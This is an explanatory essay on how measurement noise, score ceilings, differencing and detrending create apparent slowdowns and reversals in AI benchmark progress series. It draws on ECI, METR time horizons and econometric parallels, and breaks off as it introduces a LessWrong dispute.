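# False slowdowns and reversals in AI progress data: what differencing and detrending do to noisy trends

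## What an AI progress series is made of

Researchers track AI progress by testing successive models on the same benchmarks and plotting the scores against time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. A progress series lists the models' scores in order of release, on a scale where steady progress is roughly a straight line. Some charts show every model, while a record-only series keeps just those that beat every earlier score.

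Analysts usually check whether the pace has changed in such a series in one of two ways. The first is differencing, which subtracts each score from the next to get the gains, called first differences. The second is detrending, which fits a trend, subtracts it and examines what is left. Economists have long used both methods to study prices and output. Both turn measurement error into patterns, some of which look like a slowdown or a reversal even when the underlying progress is steady.

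### Three claims about a slowdown

People who say that AI progress is slowing may mean that the growth rate has fallen and will stay lower until something else changes. For example, models might have gained five points per release before and only three now. This is a claim about the slope of the underlying trend, and the date when the slope changes is called a trend break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* claims a change in the other direction, an acceleration around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer.

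Or they may mean only that the latest score is below the trend. A single disappointing model can cause that without any change in the slope.

Observers may also have noticed small gains following large ones, a pattern that noise alone will produce. Suppose capability rises by five points with every release, and one model scores three points too high by luck. The gain into that model is eight points and the gain out of it is two. A chart of gains would show progress falling by three quarters, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

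Luck can also make progress look faster than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous best result on a well-known chart within two months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) wrote that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### Trend, lasting shocks and noise

A simple model pulls apart what a score mixes together. Write yₜ for the score of the t-th model in the series:

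yₜ = a + bt + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ) + eₜ

Here a is the starting level and b is the slope, the amount that a typical release adds. (Counting in releases rather than months is a simplification, since releases come at uneven intervals.) Each u is a lasting shock, an unexpected change in capability that later models keep. For example, a training method that works better than anyone expected, and that every laboratory then copies, is a positive u. The formula adds up all the shocks through t because their effects accumulate. The final term, eₜ, is measurement noise, the error in one model's score that does not carry over to the next, such as when a faulty connection spoils some of a model's answers during testing. Both u and e average zero, and in the simplest version all the shocks and errors are independent of one another.

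A fall in the growth rate is a fall in b. A score can be below trend without any change in b if the total of shocks and noise at the latest release is negative. Noise alone can make big and small gains alternate, because each noise term e is added to one gain and subtracted from the next.

A series without lasting shocks is trend-stationary, meaning it scatters around a fixed trend and returns to it after a disturbance. If shocks do last, the series is difference-stationary. It has no fixed trend to return to, and only its gains keep a stable average and spread. The standard example is a random walk with drift, which has no measurement noise, so each score equals the previous one plus b plus a new shock.

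The distinction affects forecasts as soon as a model scores below trend. Suppose b is five points and the latest score falls three points below the line the series had followed. If the series is trend-stationary, the shortfall was noise and the best forecast for the next gain is eight points. If it is a random walk with drift, the shortfall is permanent and the best forecast is five. Around a fixed trend, the variance of the gap between score and line stays at Var(e), whereas lasting shocks add Var(u) to it with every release. A long excursion from the original line is therefore ordinary in a random walk with drift and is no evidence of a new slope.

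Real series of AI scores almost certainly contain both ingredients, and the useful question is in what proportion. The shock-to-noise ratio gives it:

q = Var(u) / Var(e)

At q = 0 the series is trend-stationary. As q grows, it looks more like a random walk with drift. Structural time-series models estimate q along with the level, slope and noise, which they treat as separate unobserved components.

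One more term is necessary. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For a series x with a stable average and spread, the autocorrelation at lag k is

ρ(k) = Cov(xₜ, xₜ₋ₖ) / Var(xₜ)

and lag 1 compares neighbours. A negative value at lag 1 means that above-average values tend to precede below-average ones, which is the pattern of large gains and small gains in statistical dress. Anyone who takes differences of a series that only needed its trend removed will put negative autocorrelation there by that very act. The name for this mistake is overdifferencing.

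### The measures and their scales

Three measures of progress supply most of the evidence on changes of pace.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. It combines many benchmarks by item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

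p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from whatever scores exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is described next. Two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, score 166 and 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

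Epoch does not use release dates in the fit, so the method does not force ECI to rise in a straight line over time. But the equal spacing of points on the scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows this particular S-curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task a model can manage. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success. It is not the time for which an AI can work alone. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; where it has no such times, it relies on estimates. Models then attempt each task several times. As METR's *Impact of modelling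 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the fitted curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is now the human time for the task, h the model's time horizon and β a slope fitted for each model. This is the ECI curve again, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty.

Analysts therefore work with the logarithm of h, on which each doubling is an equal step. The choice of scale changes how the trend looks. In Timothy Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, o1 of 40 minutes, GPT-5 of 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 of 12 hours. The gains between these models were 0.6, 2.3 and 9 hours, which looks like a sharp acceleration. On the log scale, the gains were 3.3 doublings in 21 months, 2.2 in 8 months and 2.0 in 6 months. The doublings came faster each time, but the gains look like a slowdown if the time between releases is ignored.

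Pretraining loss needs no tasks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error on text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of one, N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss, L, is better, so the series falls as models improve. The exponential of L is the perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred these two numbers to task scores, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The sampling error is tiny when N is large. But comparisons are valid only for the same text split into tokens in the same way, and the loss has a floor above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.

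### Why a ceiling looks like a slowdown

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and its gains shrink well before it reaches that limit. Under the ECI formula, one extra point of capability adds about α·p(1 − p) to the score, where p is the current score. This gain is largest at p = 50%, and at 95% it is less than a fifth as large.

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 in Epoch's fit. The table lists scores on the fitted curve at equal steps of capability. Epoch gives the first three scores, and the others continue the same curve.

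| Capability (ECI) | Expected score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | |
| 145 | 48% | 23 |
| 150 | 72% | 24 |
| 155 | 88% | 16 |
| 160 | 95% | 7 |
| 165 | 98% | 3 |

Capability rises by five points every time, and a chart of raw scores shows progress dying out.

The same thing happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Timothy Lee points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is near 93%. GPT-4.1 scored under four percentage points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, but more than ten points higher on an earlier edition of ECI, for which Epoch AI published the underlying scores. Ten points was half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in that edition.

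Floors produce the opposite illusion. In that edition, GPT-4o and o1-mini were almost eight ECI points apart but scored 0% and 1% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Over the next thirteen ECI points, up to GPT-5, the FrontierMath score rose by 26 percentage points. On FrontierMath alone, progress appeared to stall for a long time and then suddenly take off.

Many current benchmarks are close to this condition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the scores of the five best models are too close together to rank them reliably. However, its measure uses the square root of the number of questions where the standard formula uses the number itself. This makes the error margins much wider, so more benchmarks count as saturated.

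Switching to ECI or another stretched scale removes the bend but doesn't restore the lost precision. As *A benchmark is a sensor* argues, a benchmark measures a model's capability well only when that capability is near the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch's noise model, a capability estimate from a single benchmark is 2.3 times less precise at a score of 95% than at 50%, and five times less precise at 99%.

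### Where the noise comes from, and how much there is

The most familiar source of error is the sampling of questions. If a model has a true success rate p on n independent questions, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the standard error is two percentage points, which is about the smallest error in this list.

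Test conditions matter more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on prompt wording and settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of agent software, which gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company hosting a model can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and under 40% through others. Epoch also found that providers tend to serve new models worse than established ones, which lowers the newest point on a chart, where people look for a slowdown.

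The test itself also changes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. ECI values can shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index, even for models with no new results. Epoch models the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a value of exactly 0 or 100%, so it records a perfect score as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how much the results depend on this choice. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%.

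The largest problem for time horizons at present is the shortage of hard tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours. The smaller suite it used during 2025 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' time horizons fell that year, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about two years of progress at the doubling time of six or seven months that Timothy Lee uses. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as insisting that the description of these estimates as "extremely noisy" is meant seriously. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

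A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In January, one of the time-horizon work's main authors had already complained in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the numbers.

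ECI is steadier because it averages over many benchmarks. Epoch publishes each score with a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents these intervals as better justified than the earlier error bars. Their size can be roughly calculated for benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise of ten percentage points, the centre of Epoch's prior. A mid-range result on one such benchmark estimates a model's ECI with a standard error of 1.9 points. Four of them, the minimum for inclusion, give a 90% interval of about ±1.6 points, ignoring uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves. A two-point lead at the top of the table is not much bigger than that.

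A model's settings also affect its score. In the earlier edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. GPT-5 scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, although high effort did better on both mathematics benchmarks that Epoch listed for both settings.

### Errors that models share

It would be wrong to use all these intervals in the formula as the size of e. Noise here means error that varies from one model to the next, and much of the published uncertainty does not vary that way.

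METR computes its intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and recording the spread. It does this separately for each model, even though all the models were tested on the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain long tasks that suit AI unusually well, all the strong models score too high, and the error largely cancels in the difference between their scores. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, apparently from METR's staff, argues that the intervals are wide mostly because of the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant.

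Errors from the choice of tasks only partly cancel between models at the top of the range. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, because it had done especially well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. An error specific to one model distorts both the measured gain from the previous model and the measured gain to the next. Lucky attempts, a badly chosen agent program and a faulty provider have the same effect.

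ECI scores also share a source of error, though a less obvious one. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, so neither score has an interval. Their benchmark results are no more exact than other models', and fixing their scores moves that uncertainty into all the others. If GPT-5's true position were one point lower relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now at 140 would shift by about half a point and a model at 166 by nearly two.

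An error of that kind stretches the whole scale. It changes the slope without producing a zigzag in the gains or a false trend break. METR's fitting mistake similarly made the whole trend look too steep, by lowering the horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones. Errors in the human task times are harder to classify. METR finds that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length, and that its estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. These overestimates had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting them might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% under METR's standard curve, but that figure is very uncertain. Because the error affects neighbouring models near the top and has little effect on older ones, it bends the trend line upwards at the end, and averaging over recent releases will not remove the bend.

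## Why the gains of a noisy series seem to reverse

An error that affects only one model's score appears twice in a chart of gains. If the score is too high, the gain to that model looks too large and the gain from it to the next model looks too small. This causes the apparent reversals, and their size can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

### One error in two gains

Take a series with a straight trend and no lasting shocks, so that yₜ = a + bt + eₜ, and let the errors be independent with variance s². Subtracting each score from the next removes a and leaves the gain

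gₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = b + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

Its average is b, as it should be. Its variance is the sum of the variances of two independent errors:

Var(gₜ) = s² + s² = 2s²

Now compare neighbouring gains. The first contains eₜ − eₜ₋₁ and the second contains eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. The only error they have in common is eₜ, with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other, so

Cov(gₜ, gₜ₊₁) = −s²

ρ(1) = −s² / 2s² = −1/2

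Gains further apart have no error in common, and their correlation is zero.

The −1/2 depends on neither b nor s, so a very precise benchmark gives the same value as a very noisy one, as long as only noise moves the gains away from b.

The autocorrelation also implies that if the latest gain was x points above average, the best linear forecast puts the next one x/2 points below average. The forecast reverses only half of the excess because a high gain can come from good luck for the new model or bad luck for the old one. On average, each accounts for half of the excess, and only the new model's luck affects the next gain. In the earlier example, a gain of eight was followed by a gain of two, a complete reversal around the normal gain of five, because the whole excess came from the new model scoring three points too high by luck. Someone who sees only the gain of eight can't tell whether the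 new model was lucky or the old one unlucky.

A longer history improves the forecast. With two past gains, the weights are −2/3 on the latest excess and −1/3 on the one before. With three, they are −3/4, −1/2 and −1/4. As the history grows, the forecast approaches b − eₜ, a full reversal of the latest noise, because the analyst can in effect locate the trend line.

We can also show the reversal without using correlations. Of three successive errors, the second is the largest or the smallest two times in three, since each of the three is equally likely to be the middle value. If it is the largest, the gain before it is above b and the gain after it is below b, and if it is the smallest, the order is reversed. So neighbouring gains in a series with a steady trend fall on opposite sides of the average two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for independent gains with a symmetric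 spread.

### Ten releases on a straight line

In this invented example, ten models improve by exactly four points per release, so the true trend is a straight line. Testing adds the errors in the third column below.

| Release | Trend | Noise | Score | Gain | Gain minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −2 | 98 | | |
| 2 | 104 | +1 | 105 | 7 | +3 |
| 3 | 108 | −2 | 106 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 112 | +3 | 115 | 9 | +5 |
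| 5 | 116 | +4 | 120 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | −4 |
| 7 | 124 | +2 | 126 | 6 | +2 |
| 8 | 128 | −3 | 125 | −1 | −5 |
| 9 | 132 | −1 | 131 | 6 | +2 |
| 10 | 136 | −2 | 134 | 3 | −1 |

The nine gains add up to 36, so their average is 4. (It equals the true slope only because the first and last models both scored two points too low.) To get the lag-1 autocorrelation, multiply each entry in the last column by the next and add the products:

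−9 − 15 + 5 − 4 − 8 − 10 − 10 − 2 = −53

The squares of the values in the same column add up to 94, and −53/94 is −0.56, close to the theoretical −0.5. In seven of the eight neighbouring pairs, the two values lie on opposite sides of the average.

A reader who has only the scores could easily conclude that progress slowed. The average gain was (120 − 98)/4 = 5.5 points over the first five releases and (134 − 120)/4 = 3.5 points over the last five, a drop of more than a third. Progress also seems to have stalled at the sixth release and reversed at the eighth.

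Adding successive gains cancels every score between the first and last, so each half's average gain depends only on those two scores. The whole slowdown therefore comes from the errors in four of the ten scores. In the first half, the first score was two points too low and the last was four too high, which adds 6/4 = 1.5 points to the average gain. In the second half, the first score had no error and the last was two points too low, which subtracts 2/4 = 0.5 points.

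Noise of this size produces a gap of at least two points between the halves, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Fitting a straight line to each half does not help in this case, because the slopes also differ, at 5.4 and 3.3. A formal test has to account for the noise and for the analyst's freedom to choose where to split the series.

A single line through all ten scores does much better. With the releases numbered from 1 to 10, the squared distances from their midpoint of 5.5 add up to 82.5, and the least-squares slope is

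Σ(t − 5.5)yₜ / 82.5 = 317 / 82.5 = 3.84

The squared residuals add up to 49.95. Dividing by 8 (ten scores minus two fitted quantities) gives a residual variance of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 2.50. The standard error of the slope is then 2.50/√82.5 = 0.28.

Suppose the analyst instead treats the nine gains as independent measurements of the pace. Their variance is 94/8 = 11.75, and the standard error of their average is √(11.75/9) = 1.14, four times the standard error from the line. The 95% interval for the pace is 3.2 to 4.5 points per release from the line and 1.4 to 6.6 from the gains.

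Most of that extra uncertainty is spurious. The error in the average gain is (e₁₀ − e₁)/9, whose standard deviation is about 0.39 when s is 2.5. The usual formula gives 1.14 because it assumes that errors in neighbouring gains are unrelated, when they mostly cancel. An analyst who studies gains this way could therefore mistake the zigzag for changes of pace, and could also miss a real change because the standard error is inflated.

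### How often a score falls while capability rises

The drop from 126 to 125 at the eighth release is the sort of result that makes headlines, but it is quite ordinary. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a gain has mean b and standard deviation s√2, so the chance that it is negative is

P(gₜ < 0) = Φ(−b / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The squares of the ten errors average 5.2, which makes s about 2.28. With b = 4 the chance is Φ(−1.24), or about 11% at each step. That means roughly one fall in nine gains, and the example has exactly one.

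How often measured scores fall from one release to the next depends only on the ratio of slope to noise. If the typical true gain per release equals one standard deviation of the noise, scores fall 24% of the time. At two standard deviations they fall 8% of the time, and at three, less than 2%. The earlier rough calculation for the Epoch Capabilities Index put the standard error near one point for a model with four suitable benchmarks, so a model that is truly two points better than its predecessor would still score lower about one time in twelve.

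Release schedules also affect the number of falls. Suppose the laboratories in the example start releasing models twice as often, each with half the improvement. Capability still grows at the same rate per year, but b is now 2 and the chance of a fall at each release rises from 11% to 27%. Reports of models that are "worse than the last one" would therefore become much more common.

### When shocks last

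Real improvements are uneven, and models keep them. Adding a lasting shock uₜ, independent of the noise, gives

gₜ = b + uₜ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

The shock enters one gain and no other, because every later score contains it and subtraction removes it. It therefore adds Var(u) to the variance of a gain but nothing to the covariance between neighbours:

ρ(1) = −s² / (Var(u) + 2s²) = −1 / (q + 2)

where q is the shock-to-noise ratio, Var(u)/s². Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture slides on the version without a slope, derives the same formula and notes that the result must lie between −1/2 and 0. The slope makes no difference, since a constant drops out of every covariance.

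| q | Lag-1 autocorrelation of gains | Share of gain variance due to noise | Average shortfall after a gain 4 points above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.10 | 20% | 0.4 |

The third column is minus twice the second, so a long enough series of gains reveals how much of their variation is noise.

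Yearly changes in American schools' test scores had a similar problem. Around 2000, several states used these changes to reward or punish schools. Education Week (2001) reported that the economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger had found that 50 to 80% of a school's improvement from one year to the next was temporary. If those percentages are shares of the variance, they correspond to q from 2 to 0.5 and autocorrelations from −0.25 to −0.40. David Grissmer of the RAND Corporation told the newspaper that such schemes were picking out lucky and unlucky schools.

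Averaging over all of a school's pupils doesn't remove the luck from its score. Kane and Staiger (2002) explain that schools' average scores are close together, so a small fluctuation can move a school a long way up or down the rankings. They attribute these fluctuations to small samples and other one-off factors. Leading AI models are often close together as well, and the choice of agent software or hosting company can be the one-off factor that changes their ranking.

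### When neighbours share part of an error

Noise in AI scores is not always independent from one model to the next. Suppose that several successive models do unusually well with a particular agent program, and that testers later replace it. The errors in their scores will then resemble each other. A simple way to describe this is to let neighbouring errors have correlation f, errors two releases apart f², and so on. The variance and covariance of the gains become

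Var(gₜ) = 2s²(1 − f)

Cov(gₜ, gₜ₊₁) = s²(f − f² − 1 + f) = −s²(1 − f)²

and dividing one by the other gives

ρ(1) = −(1 − f) / 2

At f = 0, this is the usual −1/2. As f approaches 1, all the models have nearly the same error, and both the noise in the gains and its negative autocorrelation disappear.

This makes a weak reversal ambiguous. An autocorrelation of −0.25 could mean that lasting shocks account for half of the variance of the gains (q = 2), or that there are no lasting shocks and neighbouring errors have a correlation of one half. In principle, the lag-2 autocorrelation separates the two cases, because it is zero with lasting shocks and independent noise but −f(1 − f)/2, or −0.125 at f = 0.5, with partly shared errors. Ten releases are too few to measure a difference that small, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of how the tests were run.

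### Roll's use of the reversal

In finance, Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, used the same negative correlation to estimate a trading cost. A share dealer buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a slightly higher one, the ask. The gap between them, the spread, is a cost to everyone who trades. Data on spreads were expensive to collect in the 1980s, but Roll's method needs only the prices of past trades.

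Suppose that no news arrives and a share's true value stays constant. Each recorded price is then half the spread, S, above that value if the customer was buying, or half the spread below it if the customer was selling. This is noise with variance S²/4, so successive price changes have a covariance of −S²/4 and an autocorrelation of −1/2.

Roll reached the result by counting paths. Three successive trades can fall at the bid or the ask in eight equally likely ways. In only two of them does the price move both times: up and then down, or down and then up. Each contributes −S² with probability 1/8, which again makes −S²/4. Turning the formula round gives the spread:

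S = 2√(−Cov)

News is a lasting shock because it moves the value permanently. It makes the variance of price changes much larger and their autocorrelation much closer to zero, but it doesn't change the covariance between successive changes. Roll therefore advised ignoring the autocorrelation and using the covariance.

The same advice applies to benchmark scores. If the noise is independent, s = √(−Cov), however large the lasting shocks are. In the ten-release example, the sample covariance is −53/9 = −5.9, so the estimate of s is 2.4. The true value is 2.3, but we shouldn't usually expect an estimate from nine gains to be this close.

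Roll tried the method on shares listed on the New York and American exchanges from 1963 to 1982. The estimated spreads were larger for smaller companies, as expected if less heavily traded shares cost more to trade. But the estimates averaged 0.3% of the share price when based on daily prices and 1.7% when based on weekly prices. In theory the two should agree, because the noise enters only at the two ends of an interval, however long it is. The daily average was also negative in six of the twenty years, which is impossible for a spread.

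Roll suggested that drifting expected returns can hide the negative covariance that the bid-ask bounce creates between neighbouring price changes. When expected returns stay high or low for a while, neighbouring changes are high together or low together, which adds a positive covariance. A gradually changing slope would do the same in an AI progress series. A covariance near zero therefore doesn't prove that the scores are precise, because noise and a real change of pace can offset each other.

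### Differencing once too often

Analysts often begin by differencing any series that shows a trend. This is right for a difference-stationary series, but it overdifferences a trend-stationary one and leaves a recognisable pattern in the gains.

Time-series models describe a series like the gains as a moving average, in which each value combines a new shock with a multiple of the previous one:

gₜ = b + ξₜ + θξₜ₋₁

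When there are no lasting shocks, ξ is just the measurement noise and θ is exactly −1. When there are some, ξ blends the two kinds of disturbance, and Koopman gives the coefficient as

θ = ½(√(q² + 4q) − 2 − q)

which lies strictly between −1 and 0. At q = 1, for example, it is −0.38. The root of a moving average of this kind is the value of z at which 1 + θz equals zero. For θ = −1 the root is one, and econometricians take a moving-average root at one as the signature of overdifferencing.

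The root determines how much old gains matter when an analyst works out the latest shock from the record of gains. The analyst starts with the latest gain and corrects it for the previous shock, which must be worked out in the same way from earlier gains. At q = 1, each gain carries 38% of the weight of the one after it, so old gains soon stop mattering. At θ = −1, the weights never shrink, and the first gain in the record counts as much as the last. Statisticians call such a series non-invertible.

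This signature can be hard to detect in practice. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, point out that any trend-stationary series can be written as a series of gains whose moving-average coefficients sum to zero (here, 1 − 1). Only that sum distinguishes it from a difference-stationary series. The sum determines how much a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and no finite record contains direct evidence of that. For American output since the Second World War, they found that the classification depended on small details of the model. A model with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms made output look difference-stationary, while one with three of each made it look trend-stationary. The paper concludes that economists do not know which kind of series output is, and that it may not matter.

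Practitioners use rougher checks for overdifferencing. Nau's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models*, teaching notes from Duke University, recommends adding up the moving-average coefficients (with the opposite sign to the one used here) and removing a round of differencing if the total exceeds about 0.95. In the model above, a coefficient of 0.95 corresponds to a q of about 0.003, so the rule applies only when the variance of the noise is hundreds of times that of lasting shocks. Chang and Dickey (1994), in *Recognizing Overdifferenced Time Series*, use the inverse autocorrelation function, which is the autocorrelation function of a model after its moving-average and autoregressive parts are swapped. After the swap, an overdifferenced series resembles a random walk, so its inverse autocorrelations die away very slowly. Both methods need far more data than a typical list of AI releases provides.

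Economists disagree about how much harm overdifferencing does. Plosser and Schwert (1977), in *Estimation of a non-invertible moving average process*, simulated regressions in which every variable had been differenced once too often, and concluded that overdifferencing was not a serious problem if the analyst paid careful attention to the regression errors. In *Money, income, and sunspots* (1978), they argued that many economic relationships should be estimated using changes in the variables.

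*A Brief Parable of Over-Differencing* (Cochrane, 2018) warns against differencing, using the example of the speed at which money circulates, which should rise with interest rates. In American data from 1959 to 2011, interest rates account for 77% of the variation in the speed, with a coefficient of 0.136. After differencing, the share falls to 9% and the coefficient to 0.018. Cochrane attributes this to small errors in the data and small faults in the theory's timing, which hardly affect the large swings in the levels but swamp the short-run changes.

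The ten releases suggest that both sides have a point. Differencing alone destroys nothing except the starting level, and an analyst who knows that θ is −1 can undo the damage by weighting the gains properly. For ten scores the correct weights on the nine gains are in the ratio 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24, 21, 16, 9, which add up to 165. The weighted average is

(9×7 + 16×1 + 21×9 + 24×5 + 25×0 + 24×6 − 21×1 + 16×6 + 9×3) / 165 = 634 / 165 = 3.84

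This is exactly the slope of the fitted line. But people who look at a chart of gains do not apply these weights. They compare one bar with the next, or average a few at a time, so Cochrane's warning applies to them.

### Short series look more negative than they are

The autocorrelation calculated from a short list of gains tends to be negative even when the gains are independent, so a negative value does not have to come from measurement noise.

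The reason is that the formula measures each gain from the average of the same list. Call the deviations d₁ to dₙ. They must add up to zero, so a large positive one forces the others to be negative on balance. Squaring their sum gives

Σdᵢ² + Σdᵢdⱼ = 0, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

There are n(n − 1) such ordered pairs. If the gains are independent and have the same distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the product for a neighbouring pair averages −Σd²/(n(n − 1)), the same as for any other pair. The numerator of the autocorrelation adds up the products for the n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so it averages −Σd²/n. Dividing by Σd² gives an expected autocorrelation of −1/n.

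For nine gains, that is −0.11. Anyone who doubled its size to estimate the share of noise, as in the table above, would attribute 22% of the variance to noise in a series that had none.

Two 1954 papers in *Biometrika* studied the bias in general, for series in which each value depends on the one before. Solanas, Manolov and Sierra (2010) explain in *Lag-one autocorrelation in short series* that the result depends on the formula used for the autocorrelation. Marriott and Pope (1954), in *Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelations*, found a bias of about −(1 + 3ρ)/n for one formula, where ρ is the true autocorrelation. Kendall (1954), in *Note on Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelation*, found −1/(n − 1) for independent data with the ordinary correlation formula. For the most common formula, which is used here, the bias is roughly −(1 + 4ρ)/n.

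By these formulas, the bias is largest when the true autocorrelation is strongly positive. If deviations from a level persist, with a true autocorrelation of 0.8 between neighbours, Marriott and Pope's formula gives an average estimate of only 0.46 in a record of ten, so long-lived shocks look as if they fade quickly. The approximation becomes unreliable as the true autocorrelation approaches one. According to Kiviet and Phillips (2009), in *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias*, Kendall already suspected this, and later calculations confirmed it.

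The common formula's bias changes sign at ρ = −0.25, so it pulls estimates of strongly negative autocorrelations toward zero. For nine gains from a trend-stationary series, the expected estimate is about −0.40 instead of −0.50. Short samples therefore exaggerate the reversal when there is little of it and understate it when the gains vary only because of noise, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

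Random variation is a bigger obstacle than bias. For nine independent gains, the estimated autocorrelation has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so the example's −0.56 is only about one and a half standard deviations from the −0.11 expected without noise. Solanas and colleagues tested ten estimators in simulations and found that all had little chance of detecting real autocorrelation in series of fewer than 20 observations. Few benchmarks have 20 successive leading models before their scores approach the ceiling.

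### When taking differences is right

Differencing suits a series whose shocks last and whose noise is small. In a random walk with drift, each gain is b plus a fresh shock, so the gains are independent and the ordinary standard error of their average is correct. With a straight-line fit, successive residuals are correlated, but the usual formula for the slope's standard error treats them as independent. With ten releases, that standard error is about three and a half times too small, so an analyst who trusted it would often find changes of pace that had not happened.

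The choice affects the slope estimate less than it affects the estimate's standard error. With ten releases, the average gain is more precise than the fitted slope once q exceeds about 1.1, but even for a pure random walk the fitted slope's true standard error is only 5% larger than the average gain's. At q = 0, the average gain's true standard error is 43% larger than the fitted slope's.

Interpreting a single gain requires a much higher q. For noise to make up less than a fifth of the variance of the gains, q must be above 8, meaning that a typical lasting shock is nearly three times the size of a typical measurement error. The required q is lower for differences over longer gaps, and in Cochrane's data the relationship with interest rates reappeared in four-year changes.

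Cochrane suggests that anyone who differences data should be able to describe the errors in the data and explain why differencing does not discard more signal than noise. This may be possible for pretraining loss, which is measured on the same large body of text each time. It is much harder for two neighbouring models near the top of METR's time-horizon chart, where a single task can shift an estimate by several hours.

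## A dispute over gains from one model to the next

The same reversal appears when analysts compare many tasks across only three models. In 2022 it was central to an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, over whether anyone can predict which abilities will improve next.

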